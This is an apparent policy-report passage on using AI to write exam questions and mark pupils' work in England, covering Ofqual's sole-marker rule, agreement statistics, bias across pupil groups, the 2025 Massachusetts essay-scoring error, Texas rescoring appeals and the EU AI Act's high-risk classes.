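GCSE papers have less protection against flawed questions. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, notes that awarding organisations rarely pre-test or reuse GCSE questions. Statistics on how the questions perform are therefore usually available only after pupils have sat the paper. Until then, finding flaws depends on expert reviewers, who are as prone to automation bias as anyone else when a draft looks finished.

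In 2025, researchers in Malaysia tested how much curriculum documents improve the drafts by having GPT-4o write multiple-choice mathematics questions in Malay for the first year of secondary school. Two versions of their system used only prompts, and two also retrieved material from teachers' notes and the yearly teaching plan. One program compared the meaning of each question with the plan, and another checked whether the notes supported the answer. The versions with retrieval did better on both measures. But automatic checks like these can't predict how many 13-year-olds will get a question right, or whether the wrong options will attract pupils who make mistakes such as adding the denominators when they add fractions.

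English awarding organisations seem to have published little about their own use of AI to write questions. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* mentions "question development" among the uses of AI in projects showcased at its awards, but gives no results for it. Exam boards could usefully publish the share of AI-drafted questions that pass each stage of review, alongside the same figure for questions drafted by people.

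### Five kinds of marking system

Machines were marking essays long before ChatGPT. Automated scoring is well established in the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study, and in the TOEFL test of English. People now use "AI marking" for very different systems, which Williamson compares:

| System | How it produces a mark | Same answer, same mark? | Can experts explain the mark? | Who controls the training data? |
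|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Applies rules that examiners have set | Yes | Yes | No training needed |
| Feature-based engine | Measures chosen features of the text, such as range of vocabulary, and combines them to predict a human mark | Yes | Yes | Its builders |
| Neural network trained for the task | Finds its own features in answers that people have marked | Yes | No | Its builders |
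| Fine-tuned language model | Adapts a general model with answers that people have marked | Not always | No | Its builders control only the marked answers |
| General language model | Gets the mark scheme in a prompt, perhaps with a few marked examples | Not always | No | The company that made the model |

Fixed rules suit questions with few possible answers. If the answer is "oxygen", examiners decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol is acceptable. For 2/3 + 1/6, a rule can accept any fraction equal to 5/6, which would prevent the error with 10/12 described earlier.

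Essays need more flexible marking engines. The builders of a feature-based engine can include essay length as a feature, because longer essays often get higher marks from human markers and including it brings the engine's marks closer to theirs. But a longer essay isn't necessarily better, and pupils who found out that length counts could write more to raise their marks. An expert can see that a feature-based engine uses length and remove it, whereas researchers have to infer from a neural network's marks what raises a score.

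General language models are attractive for marking exams with new questions every year, such as GCSEs, but these are also the exams where their marks are hardest to justify. Before the exam, there are no pupils' answers on which to train a dedicated system, whereas a general model can start as soon as it has the mark scheme. But in the essay studies that Williamson cites, systems trained for one question still tended to do better than general ones.

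A general model may also give the same essay different marks on different days. Testers can reduce the role of chance by turning down a setting called temperature, but in one 2024 study this made some models' marks more variable, and the researchers could not explain why.

Asking the model to justify its marks does not solve the problem, because it can write a fluent reason for giving an essay 7 out of 10 that does not reflect how it arrived at the 7. An examiner can check whether the reason is true of the essay, but that check does not show whether the model would have given 8 to the same argument in a different style, or whether it took any account of the last two pages.

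For short answers, some systems avoid much of this difficulty by matching responses to ones a person has already marked. If 100,000 pupils add 2/3 and 1/6, they will probably write no more than a few hundred different answers. An examiner could mark each one once, and the software would apply that mark to every pupil who wrote the same answer. The method is of little use for essays because no two are alike.

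Most English exam scripts are still handwritten, so software has to turn the scanned pages into text before any of these systems can start. Newer handwriting-recognition software built on language models tends to output likely words instead of the ones on the page. If it silently changed "recieve" to "receive", pupils would get spelling marks they hadn't earned.

### Combining people and machines

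The risk to pupils depends as much on the place of AI in the marking process as on the type of system:

| Design | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI as sole marker | Watch the overall statistics | Nobody reads a pupil's answer |
| AI marks first, with a read-behind | Score a sample of the answers again | Most pupils' marks still come from AI alone |
| AI as one of two markers | Mark every answer, and settle large differences | Little time saved |
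| AI checks human markers | Mark every answer, and look again where the AI's mark is far from theirs | People and AI may make the same mistake |

A read-behind costs little, but it can miss a fault that affects few pupils. Suppose AI marks 100,000 essays and examiners re-mark 5,000 of them. One group makes up 2% of pupils, and the AI wrongly takes a mark off half of their essays. The sample will contain about 100 essays from that group, including about 50 with this error. These errors affect only 1% of the sample, so they will look like ordinary disagreement unless someone analyses the group separately.

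Even if the examiners notice the fault, they have to decide what to do about it. Williamson asks whether they would need to re-mark every essay if nobody can explain why the AI got some of them wrong. If so, the awarding organisation needs enough trained examiners on standby in August to re-mark them all by hand, and it loses much of the saving.

A person who has to approve every AI mark can come to trust the marks too readily (automation bias), so it is better for the person and the AI to mark separately. Where two people already mark each essay, AI could replace one of them and save substantial money. England's exam boards can't afford to have two people mark every script, so adding AI as a second marker there would provide an extra check but save no money.

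In some designs, AI marks most of the responses and passes the unusual ones to people. This is efficient, but two pupils' essays in the same exam may then be judged in different ways, which is hard to defend unless the two methods give very similar results. Another option is for AI to mark spelling and grammar while an examiner marks the argument. Both may then reward the same quality, such as a clear sentence, and give the pupil credit twice.

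AI seems most useful as a check on human markers. If an examiner gives an essay 3 out of 12 and the AI gives it 9, a senior examiner rereads it. When the AI is wrong, this usually takes a few minutes of the senior examiner's time. If one examiner's marks often differ from the AI's, that examiner may need more training. The check will miss an essay that both have misjudged in the same way, but nobody would have reread that essay without the AI either.

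### How to read a kappa of 0.8

Suppliers often support their systems with quadratic weighted kappa, the measure of agreement that Oak used for its lesson judge. Suppose a person and an AI each mark 100 essays from 0 to 2:

| | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Person gives 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Person gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
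| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 80 essays and differ by one mark on the other 20. To get kappa, we square each difference and compare the total with what chance would produce:

1. Each of the 20 disagreements counts as 1² = 1, so the observed total is 20. A difference of two marks would have counted as 2² = 4, but there are none.
2. If the AI had given out the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, each cell would contain its row total times its column total, divided by 100. The four cells with a one-mark difference would hold 12.5 essays each, which adds 50 to the total. The two cells with a two-mark difference would hold 6.25 each, or 12.5 together, and at 4 apiece they add another 50. The total expected by chance is 100.
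3. Kappa is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8.

Kappa depends on how widely the marks are spread. Suppose the person and the AI again agree on 80 essays, with five essays in each cell where their marks differ by one, but the agreed essays are split 5, 70 and 5 across the three marks instead of 20, 40 and 20. Most essays now get a 1, so chance alone would produce much less disagreement, a total of 40. Kappa falls to 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, although the number and size of the AI's errors haven't changed.

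The kappa an AI marker should reach depends on the test. A kappa of 0.8 would be disappointing if two trained examiners reached 0.9 on the same essays, but impressive if they reached only 0.6. Williamson also points to guidance that calls for stronger evidence when AI is the only marker than when it gives one of two marks.

### What agreement leaves out

A kappa of 0.8 can hide serious unfairness. In the first table, the AI marked ten essays one mark too low and ten one mark too high, if we take the person's marks as correct. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 pupils are still learning English, and that they wrote all ten of the essays marked too low:

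| | Essays | One mark too low | Same mark | One mark too high | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learning English | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Other pupils | 80 | 0 | 70 | 10 | +0.125 |
| All pupils | 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Kappa is still 0.8, and the AI's average mark is the same as the human marker's. Only the breakdown by group shows that half of the English learners lost a mark. This is why, under established frameworks for automated marking, testers should repeat the main checks for each group of pupils.

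Marking errors that always go in the same direction add up over a whole exam, while random errors mostly cancel out. Suppose an exam has 20 questions worth 40 marks in all. If the marker gets one question in five wrong by a single mark, up or down at random, a pupil's total will typically be off by about two marks. An English learner who loses an average of half a mark per question will lose about ten. A single AI system applies the same bias to every script in the country, whereas human markers differ in their biases.

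Agreement with human marks is equally weak evidence of validity, because a machine can match them for the wrong reasons. An engine that mainly rewarded length and rare words might agree well with examiners as long as good writers also wrote longer essays with rarer words. It would fail once schools taught pupils to pad their essays. Researchers who tested essay-marking systems in 2023 found that shuffled words and elaborate, on-topic nonsense fooled systems built on BERT, an early language model, more easily than they fooled a feature-based engine.

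The human marks may not deserve full trust either. If examiners give too much credit for neat grammar, an AI trained on their marks will learn to do the same, and its high kappa will partly reflect this shared mistake. Agreement with examiners can show that the AI predicts the marks a person would give, but an awarding organisation also needs a validity argument to claim that those marks measure good writing.

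Such an argument has several links. For a GCSE essay, the question has to prompt the kind of writing the course teaches, the mark has to reflect the quality of that writing, and the result has to give some indication of how the pupil would write on other occasions and at the next stage of education. AI marking mostly threatens the second link, but it can also weaken the first if pupils who know that a machine will read their essay tailor their writing to it.

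Some of the evidence is easy to collect. Testers can have the AI mark the same essays several times, and again after each update. They can change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the pupil's name or the order of two independent paragraphs, and see whether the mark changes. Subject experts can read the essays on which AI and people differ most. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, has published a worked example of this kind for essays marked by GPT-4. Its researchers concluded in 2024 that the evidence was too weak to justify reporting the model's scores unless human marks or an older scoring engine supported them. They also warned that collecting all this evidence could reduce the apparent savings from using a ready-made model.

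Defenders of AI marking object that nobody expects human examiners to explain their marks fully. An examiner can't fully explain why an essay deserves 14 and not 15, and some philosophers argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. The best reply is that exams don't rely on one examiner's judgement. They also rely on training, shared mark schemes, monitoring and reviews, which were designed around the mistakes people make. This seems right, but it doesn't show that AI marks can never be good enough. It supports building similar safeguards around AI, which awarding organisations could do.

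### Accuracy so far

Most published studies tested models that are now old. In 2024, a team led by Owen Henkel found that GPT-4, without special training, could mark short answers to reading questions about as well as expert human markers. They thought it could be useful for low-stakes tests. The same year, Gerd Kortemeyer reached a similar conclusion, that GPT-4 could give meaningful feedback on open answers but might not be ready for high-stakes exams.

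Results for essays have been less encouraging. Johnson and Zhang, also in 2024, asked GPT-4o to score essays without giving it any marked examples, and then to predict each writer's race or ethnicity. The model was better at predicting race or ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. The difference between its marks and human marks also varied by group. Johnson and Zhang suspected that the features that revealed a writer's background also distorted the marks, but they could not identify those features.

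The leading models of late 2026 would very probably agree with examiners more often than GPT-4 did. But a model could improve for most pupils and stay just as unfair to a few, so awarding organisations need new studies that test current models on real exam scripts and report results for each group of pupils.

The e-Assessment Association cites one project with "more than 91% agreement" with moderated marks across tens of thousands of responses. The system passed answers to people when its confidence was low. This is promising, but the association doesn't name the model or the type of question, and 91% is much better on a ten-mark question than on a one-mark question. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the difficult answers that went to people. If agreement were 91% on each of 20 separate questions, only about 15% of pupils would get exactly the moderated mark on every question.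 However, many of the differences would cancel out in the total, and human markers differ too.

### Ofqual's rule

Ofqual told all awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, and repeated this in a policy paper in April 2024. Its reasons were that its regulations require human judgement in marking and that AI marks might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain (Ofqual, 2024). It called its approach precautionary. About 240 awarding organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year in England, so a faulty system could affect many people before anyone noticed.

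According to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, published by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, AI may not be the sole marker of work that counts towards a qualification because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about attainment. Gateway adds that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves, so a teacher who let a chatbot decide the marks for such coursework would break it. Using the chatbot to mark a class quiz would not break the rule, because Ofqual does not regulate quizzes.

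The rule does not cover computer marking in which experts have fixed every decision in advance. Ofqual does not count this as AI because the system cannot adapt beyond its instructions. A machine may therefore mark a multiple-choice paper on its own, and presumably also a fraction sum with a fixed list of acceptable answers.

In Williamson's view, how much human monitoring counts as real oversight remains a key question for regulators. If examiners re-marked one script in a thousand, AI would no longer be the only marker in the system, but it would still be the only marker for 999 of every thousand pupils. Williamson writes that AI as "a sole or primary marker" would not comply, which seems to rule out having AI mark first and examiners re-mark only a small sample.

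Ofqual published a new version of the policy on 16 July 2026 at the request of three ministers, including those responsible for technology and business. The 2024 introduction focused on the "new considerations" that generative AI had raised. The new introduction puts more weight on efficiency, productivity and growth, and the first aim it lists is to enable safe innovation. The policy's substance has changed less than its tone. In *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, the teachers' association BATOD passes on a notice in which Ofqual says that its "regulatory approach remains the same". The policy now deals separately with how awarding organisations may use AI and how students' use of it affects assessment. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* identifies marking, invigilation and question writing as the uses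 that matter to exam boards.

Ofqual's chief regulator has also softened his position on AI marking a little. Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, wrote in January that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking", but was promising for quality assurance and for training markers. FE Week reports that by July he acknowledged that AI could cut the cost of marking and make it more accurate.

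Bauckham's main argument is about trust. Pupils sit exams on the understanding that a trained examiner will read their work and that they can challenge the mark. If nobody can explain how AI arrived at a mark, pupils have little basis for challenging it. He thinks even a technically perfect system would fail if people didn't understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes. Other regulators share some of this caution, and EU law classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk.

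This is a good argument against replacing examiners without public consent, but a weaker one against aiming for accuracy. Pupils who get the wrong grade from a tired examiner are also let down, and most of them never find out. If trials showed that AI and examiners together made far fewer mistakes, Ofqual would have to justify keeping a familiar process that produced more wrong grades.

### The case for moving faster

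The e-Assessment Association argues roughly that examiners get tired and drift from the standard over a long marking season, which is why exam boards already monitor and moderate them. It therefore wants regulators to ask whether AI can make the existing process more accurate and consistent, rather than whether AI is perfect. It accepts that people should keep oversight. Its members include companies that sell such systems, and RM, a supplier in this market, is adding AI marking to its platform.

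The association proposes the right comparison, but few suppliers have published the evidence it requires. To know whether AI improves an exam, an awarding organisation would have to mark the same scripts through two complete processes, one with AI and one without, and have senior examiners judge the results without knowing which process produced each mark. It could do this now without breaking any rule, because the AI marks would not count.

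Cost and speed are stronger arguments for AI marking. It could produce results earlier and make it affordable to set more questions that need long written answers. But many examiners are teachers, who bring detailed knowledge of what good answers look like back to their schools. If exam boards hired far fewer of them, schools would lose that knowledge, and boards would lose the people who could take over when the software failed.

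### States where the machine marks first

Several American states already use machines to score writing in official tests and have learned some of the practical limits. They have also had failures, including a scoring error in Massachusetts in 2025.

In Texas, an engine scores written answers and sends those it scores with the least confidence to human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* found that the engine did poorly on the answers it had flagged as uncertain. The state wanted this result because it means the flag picks out the right answers. On a full random sample, every question met the agency's criteria. But the flag does not catch errors the engine makes with high confidence. If the engine has learned to undervalue a certain style of writing, it may give that style low marks with high confidence.

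New Hampshire returned to human essay marking in 2024, after at least five years of computer-assisted scoring, because it had new writing prompts (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Teachers had helped to develop the prompts, and the scoring engine from the testing company Cambium had not been trained on them. The human marks were intended partly to train the engine for later years. English exam boards would have the same problem with new questions every summer if they used a system that needs marked examples.

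The most recent case is New Jersey, which in 2026 introduced adaptive versions of its annual tests, which choose questions according to a pupil's earlier answers. Michael Yaple, the education department's spokesperson, told GovTech that an AI system would score the written answers and people would review any it identified as "unusual" or "borderline". He said regular checks would make sure that machine and human scores matched. Ofqual's rule seems to exclude this arrangement, in which AI marks first and people review only some of the answers. The checks Yaple described measure agreement between machine and human scores, which can be high even when one group loses marks, as the example of the English learners shows.

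The writing test suits machine marking better than most GCSE papers do. It has one long task, which pupils type, and the same two-part scoring guide, covering composition and conventions such as spelling, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. An English exam board has to mark answers on topics as different as photosynthesis and *Macbeth*, most of them by hand and each with its own mark scheme.

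Even so, people did much of the scoring in the first year. The New Jersey Department of Education's *2026 NJSLA A and NJGPA A Standard Setting presentation* (2026) attributes late results partly to "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and partly to the need for new pass marks, which officials could set only once the scoring was complete. People probably scored so much by hand because the prompts were too new for the engine, as in New Hampshire, though the department may also have wanted more human scores for a test with new standards.

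New Jersey schools received the reports for the state's graduation test on 17 August and those for the annual tests on 18 September, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports*. The department promises the 2027 annual results by 30 June, eleven weeks earlier in the year. Not having to set the pass marks again could save time, so faster results alone would not prove that the scoring engine had taken over the marking. The share of essays that people still have to read would be a better guide, along with a comparison of human and machine marks for English learners and other groups.

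## How are wrong content and wrong marks found and put right?

In spring 2025, scoring software gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests. People were supposed to read a tenth of the essays as a check, but the state learned of the problem only after a teacher looked at some pupils' scores.

### The Massachusetts error

The tests, called MCAS, are for pupils in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10. Every summer the state sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes three of these essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, thought one score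 was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state education department says the checks also covered the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches, and the problem was resolved by early August. Families usually get their reports in the fall, so most probably never saw a wrong score. The department gave its figures after a television station, NBC10, reported the story.

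The department blamed a temporary technical issue, which it said had affected one or two pupils on average in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district, so it may have meant one or two per school. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for American schools, reports that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays and found unjustified deductions, for example where pupils had quoted the passage without quotation marks. If this second-hand account is right, some of the errors came from how the software judged writing, and fixing a temporary glitch would not prevent them next time.

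The error could not keep anyone from getting a diploma. Nemasket Week's *Middleboro school district MCAS scores show decline in results* explains that Massachusetts voters had removed the test as a graduation requirement the previous November.

Massachusetts does not seem to have announced any change to essay scoring for 2026. Pupils wrote essays again that spring, and the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education published examples in its *2026 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guides* (2026). From spring 2027, the tests for grades 3 to 5 will have no essays, according to the department's *MCAS Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Anticipated New Test Designs*. This will remove the risk of essay-scoring errors for the youngest pupils, but it is part of a wider redesign of the English tests, and the state has not presented it as a response to the error.

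### Reading one essay in ten

In grades 3 to 8, the software scores each essay first, and trained people then score 10% of the essays again as a check, called a read-behind. In grade 10, the software and a person each score every essay once. The department describes this design in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, last updated on 26 September 2025. The department's spokesperson gave Boston.com the same 10% figure that month, so the design evidently applied to the 2025 tests.

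The software was very probably Project Essay Grade, which scored the same essay questions in Rhode Island that spring, according to Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, it scores an essay using about 850 measured features, from word count to patterns of style.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the 750,000 essays independently had a 10% chance of being read by a person. People would then read about 75,000 essays, including about 140 of the 1,400 with wrong scores. There is practically no chance that they would read none of the 1,400. But in a class with two affected essays, the chance that nobody would read either is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With three affected essays, it is still 73%.

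| Share of essays that people read | Affected essays they would read, out of 1,400 | Chance that they read neither of two in a class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 81% |
| 25% | 350 | 56% |
| 50% | 700 | 25% |
| 78% | 1,092 | 5% |

Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results. That is true if the aim is to protect every class, but people would then have to read most of the essays, and the state would save little by using software. But 140 essays should be plenty to discover that something has gone wrong.

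The read-behind apparently did not reveal the fault, perhaps because readers gave the right scores to the essays they saw and nobody asked why the software had been so far off. Or nobody may have compared the human and software scores, in which case the read-behind could not have checked the software. Cognia's Rhode Island report states that the scoring design "yields no paired human–machine scores" for essays. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% read-behind, since the report also describes the two states' scoring as identical.

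### How averages hide a small fault

Massachusetts tested automated scoring before relying on it. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) told its board that an early pilot on one essay from 2017 showed very high agreement with expert scorers, and that the state then had an engine rescore close to 400,000 answers from 2018. High overall agreement is useful evidence, but a fault like the one in 2025 would barely change it. The 1,400 essays in that case were 0.19% of the total, so even if every one had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points.

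Ordinary disagreement between markers also makes faults harder to find. In 2025, pairs of trained people scored over 7,000 answers to a third-grade reading question from Massachusetts and Rhode Island on a scale from 0 to 3. Their scores matched 61% of the time and differed by at least two points about 3% of the time. If people and software differed as often on essays, 75,000 comparisons would produce about 2,400 gaps of that size in a normal year, and the 140 faulty essays would hardly stand out.

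Two careful markers will almost never differ by as much as 0 and 6 out of 7, so one such gap should be enough to start a wider check. Someone should read other essays on the same question, or essays that went through the software at about the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that all 1,400 wrongly marked essays had been in one batch of 5,000. People would have read about 500 essays from that batch and found 140 of them wrongly marked, or 28%, which anyone looking at the batch separately would have noticed.

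Testing companies already use a quicker method to check human scorers. Measurement Incorporated, which did the scoring for Cognia, slips answers with known scores into each scorer's work at a rate of 5%. If a scorer does badly on them, supervisors can void that person's scores for the period and have someone else rescore the answers. Running the same check on scoring software would cost very little. If a fault spoiled 28% of scores at random, 20 essays with known scores would reveal it 99.9% of the time, but they would miss a fault that affected only a style of writing absent from those 20.

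### Records for finding the cause

Once someone has found a wrong mark, a faulty worksheet or a bad explanation, an investigator has to work out how it came about and what else it affected. Ofqual requires something similar of English exam boards that break its rules. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament that a board must analyse the root cause and prevent a repeat (the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026)). With AI, this is possible only if the system kept the right records at the time:

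| Record | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| The prompt, including the supplier's hidden instructions | Whether the request itself caused the fault |
| The source: retrieved passages, answer key or mark scheme | Whether the approved material was already wrong |
| The model version, settings, time and batch | Which other outputs may have the same fault |
| The original output and every later change | Whether the software or a person introduced the error |
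| The reviewer and their decision | What else that person approved |
| Everyone who received the output | Whom to tell, and whose work to check again |

Suppose an AI-made quiz wrongly rejects 10/12 as an answer to 2/3 + 1/6. If the mistake came from a passage in the library, every quiz based on that passage needs checking. If the model introduced it, the supplier should check other quizzes made by the same version of the model. If a teacher changed a correct key by mistake, probably only that teacher's copies need checking. Without records showing where the mistake came from, the supplier would have to check everything or guess.

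Rerunning the prompt cannot replace a record of the original answer, because the new answer may differ and the supplier may have changed the model. The records therefore have to be kept at least until the period for complaints and appeals ends. Because they contain pupils' work, schools should limit who can read them.

### A way to report faults

The Lowell teacher could object during a recognised period, and leaders passed the complaint on. ClassCloud sensibly advises other districts to give teachers a short reporting form that goes directly to a named person before scores become final, which costs almost nothing. Timing also matters, because a reporting period in July depends on teachers being willing to read essays during their holidays.

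An AI tutor could have a "this looks wrong" button beside each reply. The button should automatically attach the conversation and the tutor's version number to the report, since a ten-year-old can't be expected to describe them. Pupils usually don't know when they have just learned something false, so suppliers can't rely on their reports alone. Teachers and parents also need a way to report replies they see later.

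One report of an error in an answer key is enough to trigger action, because anyone can check a sum like 2/3 + 1/6 in under a minute. The supplier can withdraw the quiz immediately and investigate afterwards. A complaint that an explanation was confusing is harder to judge, so it makes sense to look for similar complaints about the same topic or version before acting. Whoever reported the fault should hear the outcome, or they may not report the next one.

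### Finding everyone affected

Correcting a mistake only for the person who complained leaves it in other pupils' work. A recheck can miss some pupils even when a testing company sets out to check everyone. In March 2006, the College Board, which runs the American SAT admissions test, admitted giving wrong scores to 4,000 students. Less than two weeks later, it learned that its contractor had left 27,000 of 495,000 tests out of the recheck (Honawar, 2006, *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors; Vows Policy Changes*). Those tests contained another 375 scores that were too low. The contractor needed a list of every test and a count at the end to confirm that none was missing.

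Texas reviews some answers whether or not a school asks. In 2026, subject experts rechecked answers in which pupils type only a number, word or phrase. About 27,200 pupils gained credit, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million tests, according to *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026). The ratings of nine schools and five districts rose as a result. The state's automated scoring engine had not marked any of these answers, so conventional marking needs this kind of review too.

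Short answers are easy to correct in this way because many pupils write the same thing. Once the experts decide to accept an answer, a computer can find every pupil who gave it. A faulty worksheet is harder to recall. The supplier can replace the file and alert every teacher who downloaded it, but it cannot retrieve the photocopies or the version a teacher emailed to a colleague.

AI tutors are the hardest case because every reply can be different. In the imaginary case of Amina, whose tutor taught her to get 3/6 for 2/3 + 1/6, the supplier would have to search for every reply about adding fractions from the same version of the tutor. Someone would then have to read those likely to contain the error, starting with replies sent to pupils who have since made the same mistake.

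Families then need to know what happened to their own child. A useful notice about a mark gives the old and new scores, explains the cause in plain words, and names any decision the school will reconsider. Parents who read only that "some pupils" had problems with "a technical issue" cannot tell whether their child was one of them.

### A wrong mark and a wrong explanation

Correcting a score in a database can take seconds, but decisions based on the old score may be harder to reverse. In 2000, a contractor's error gave more than 47,000 Minnesota pupils wrong scores on a mathematics test. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reports that 7,930 of them were told they had failed when they had passed, and that 54 final-year pupils were wrongly denied diplomas. Rescoring could not undo a missed graduation ceremony or a summer of unnecessary revision. In Mississippi,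 12 students became eligible to graduate only after a contractor corrected faulty scoring settings, according to Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds*.

A wrong mark can be rescored, but deleting a tutor's wrong explanation doesn't change what the pupil now believes, and ten minutes of practice with the wrong method may have made it feel natural. The teacher has to find out whether the pupil still uses the method, explain why it fails, and set new practice. With Amina, the teacher could start by asking whether adding 1/6 to 2/3 can make it smaller. A week later, the teacher should give her a different sum, because she may repeat the correction on the day and then go back to the old method.

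An exam board can take several weeks to correct a mark if no one has acted on it yet. An AI tutor's mistake is more urgent because it does more harm with every lesson that builds on it. The supplier should therefore warn teachers as soon as it has confirmed the fault, even before it knows how many pupils were affected.

### Appeals when AI is the main marker

In his evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee in January 2026, Bauckham called the right to challenge a grade "a principle of natural justice". A student who thinks a mark is wrong should be able to have a different person look at the work. He thought this would be "quite complex and difficult" if AI had done the original marking. One problem is what to do if a person finds a mistake but the AI still gives the same mark. He also asked what an overturned mark would mean for the other candidates marked by the same system: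 "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

When a human reviewer and the AI disagree on a mark, the problem is easier to solve. The exam board can decide that the reviewer's mark counts, as long as the reviewer marks the work before seeing the AI's score.

Texas already runs appeals of this kind on a large scale. In spring 2026, schools made 64,489 requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading tests, up from 2,758 two years earlier (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The automated scoring engine had originally given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given the rest.

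The corrections don't show that the engine makes more mistakes than people do. People review only about a quarter of the scores, yet those scores account for 42% of the corrections. This doesn't show that people are less accurate either, because they get many of the answers that are difficult for the engine to score, and schools choose which scores to challenge. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all the written answers, but this isn't a reliable error rate because nobody rescored most of the others.

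### Does a second human mark settle the matter?

A second mark may differ from the first even if neither marker did anything wrong. On the third-grade reading question from Massachusetts and Rhode Island, two trained people gave different scores 39% of the time, and neither was much stricter overall. A second reading would therefore have raised roughly one score in five by chance alone. The Texas figure is about the same, although the tests and scales differ.

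School leaders in Texas have used the results of rescoring to argue that the engine is unreliable. In Dallas, about a third of the tests that the district sent back received higher scores. An appeal judge, Scott Brister, disagreed and wrote that such questions "do not lend themselves to precise scores" (Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*). His objection was reasonable, particularly because a district will naturally send back the answers that it thinks scored too low. But the same figures don't show that the engine is reliable either. To find out, the state could have people re-mark a random sample of unchallenged answers, some first scored by the engine and some by people, without telling the markers which were which. If they raised the engine's scores more often than people's scores for similar answers, the engine would be too strict.

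A second human mark meets part of Bauckham's concern, because the student gets a decision from a person who can give reasons for it. But it doesn't help a student with the same wrong mark who never appeals, and whether anyone appeals can depend on what their school knows. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that requests for rescoring used to be rare and rose as superintendents talked to each other about the process.

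An exam board that used AI as its main marker would also need to treat appeals as reports of possible faults in the AI's marking. If an examiner's re-mark differed from the AI's by one mark, the board could correct that student's result and do nothing more. If the difference was very large, or the same small difference appeared in several appeals, examiners should re-mark a sample of similar scripts from students who had not appealed. If the sample confirmed a fault, the board would have to re-mark every script of that kind without waiting for requests. It would need examiners on standby and records that identify those scripts.

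## Who is legally answerable for an error?

Re-marking a script or reteaching a rule corrects an error, but it doesn't settle who had a duty to prevent it, or who pays for the harm. The answer depends on the kind of error. Take three imaginary pupils:

- Amina, from the earlier example, learns from an AI tutor to add the numerators and keep the larger denominator.
- Daniel takes an AI placement test that puts him in too low a mathematics group, where he stays for a year.
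- Esther fails a qualification because an AI marker wrongly takes marks off her essay.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" uses, which are legal but regulated. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as it has stood since July 2026. It includes four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
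- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or can access
- watching for cheating during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this list to particular products. Esther's marker is high-risk because its marks count towards a final result. Daniel's test is also high-risk, even if a teacher can overrule it, because it recommends a course level. Amina's tutor is not high-risk as long as it only gives feedback and guidance. It would become high-risk if it also produced graded reports that her teacher used to decide her final marks.

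The tutor is less clearly outside the high-risk rules than the draft suggests. A tutor that judges an answer wrong and then picks the next exercise seems to evaluate learning in order to steer it, which is what the Act describes. The Commission's guidelines limit the clause to assessment that counts towards a grade or a decision about the pupil's path, but courts don't have to follow them. The narrow reading is also odd, because an adaptive tutor that gave Daniel easy exercises all year would probably escape the high-risk rules, even though it could hold him back as much as the bottom group would.

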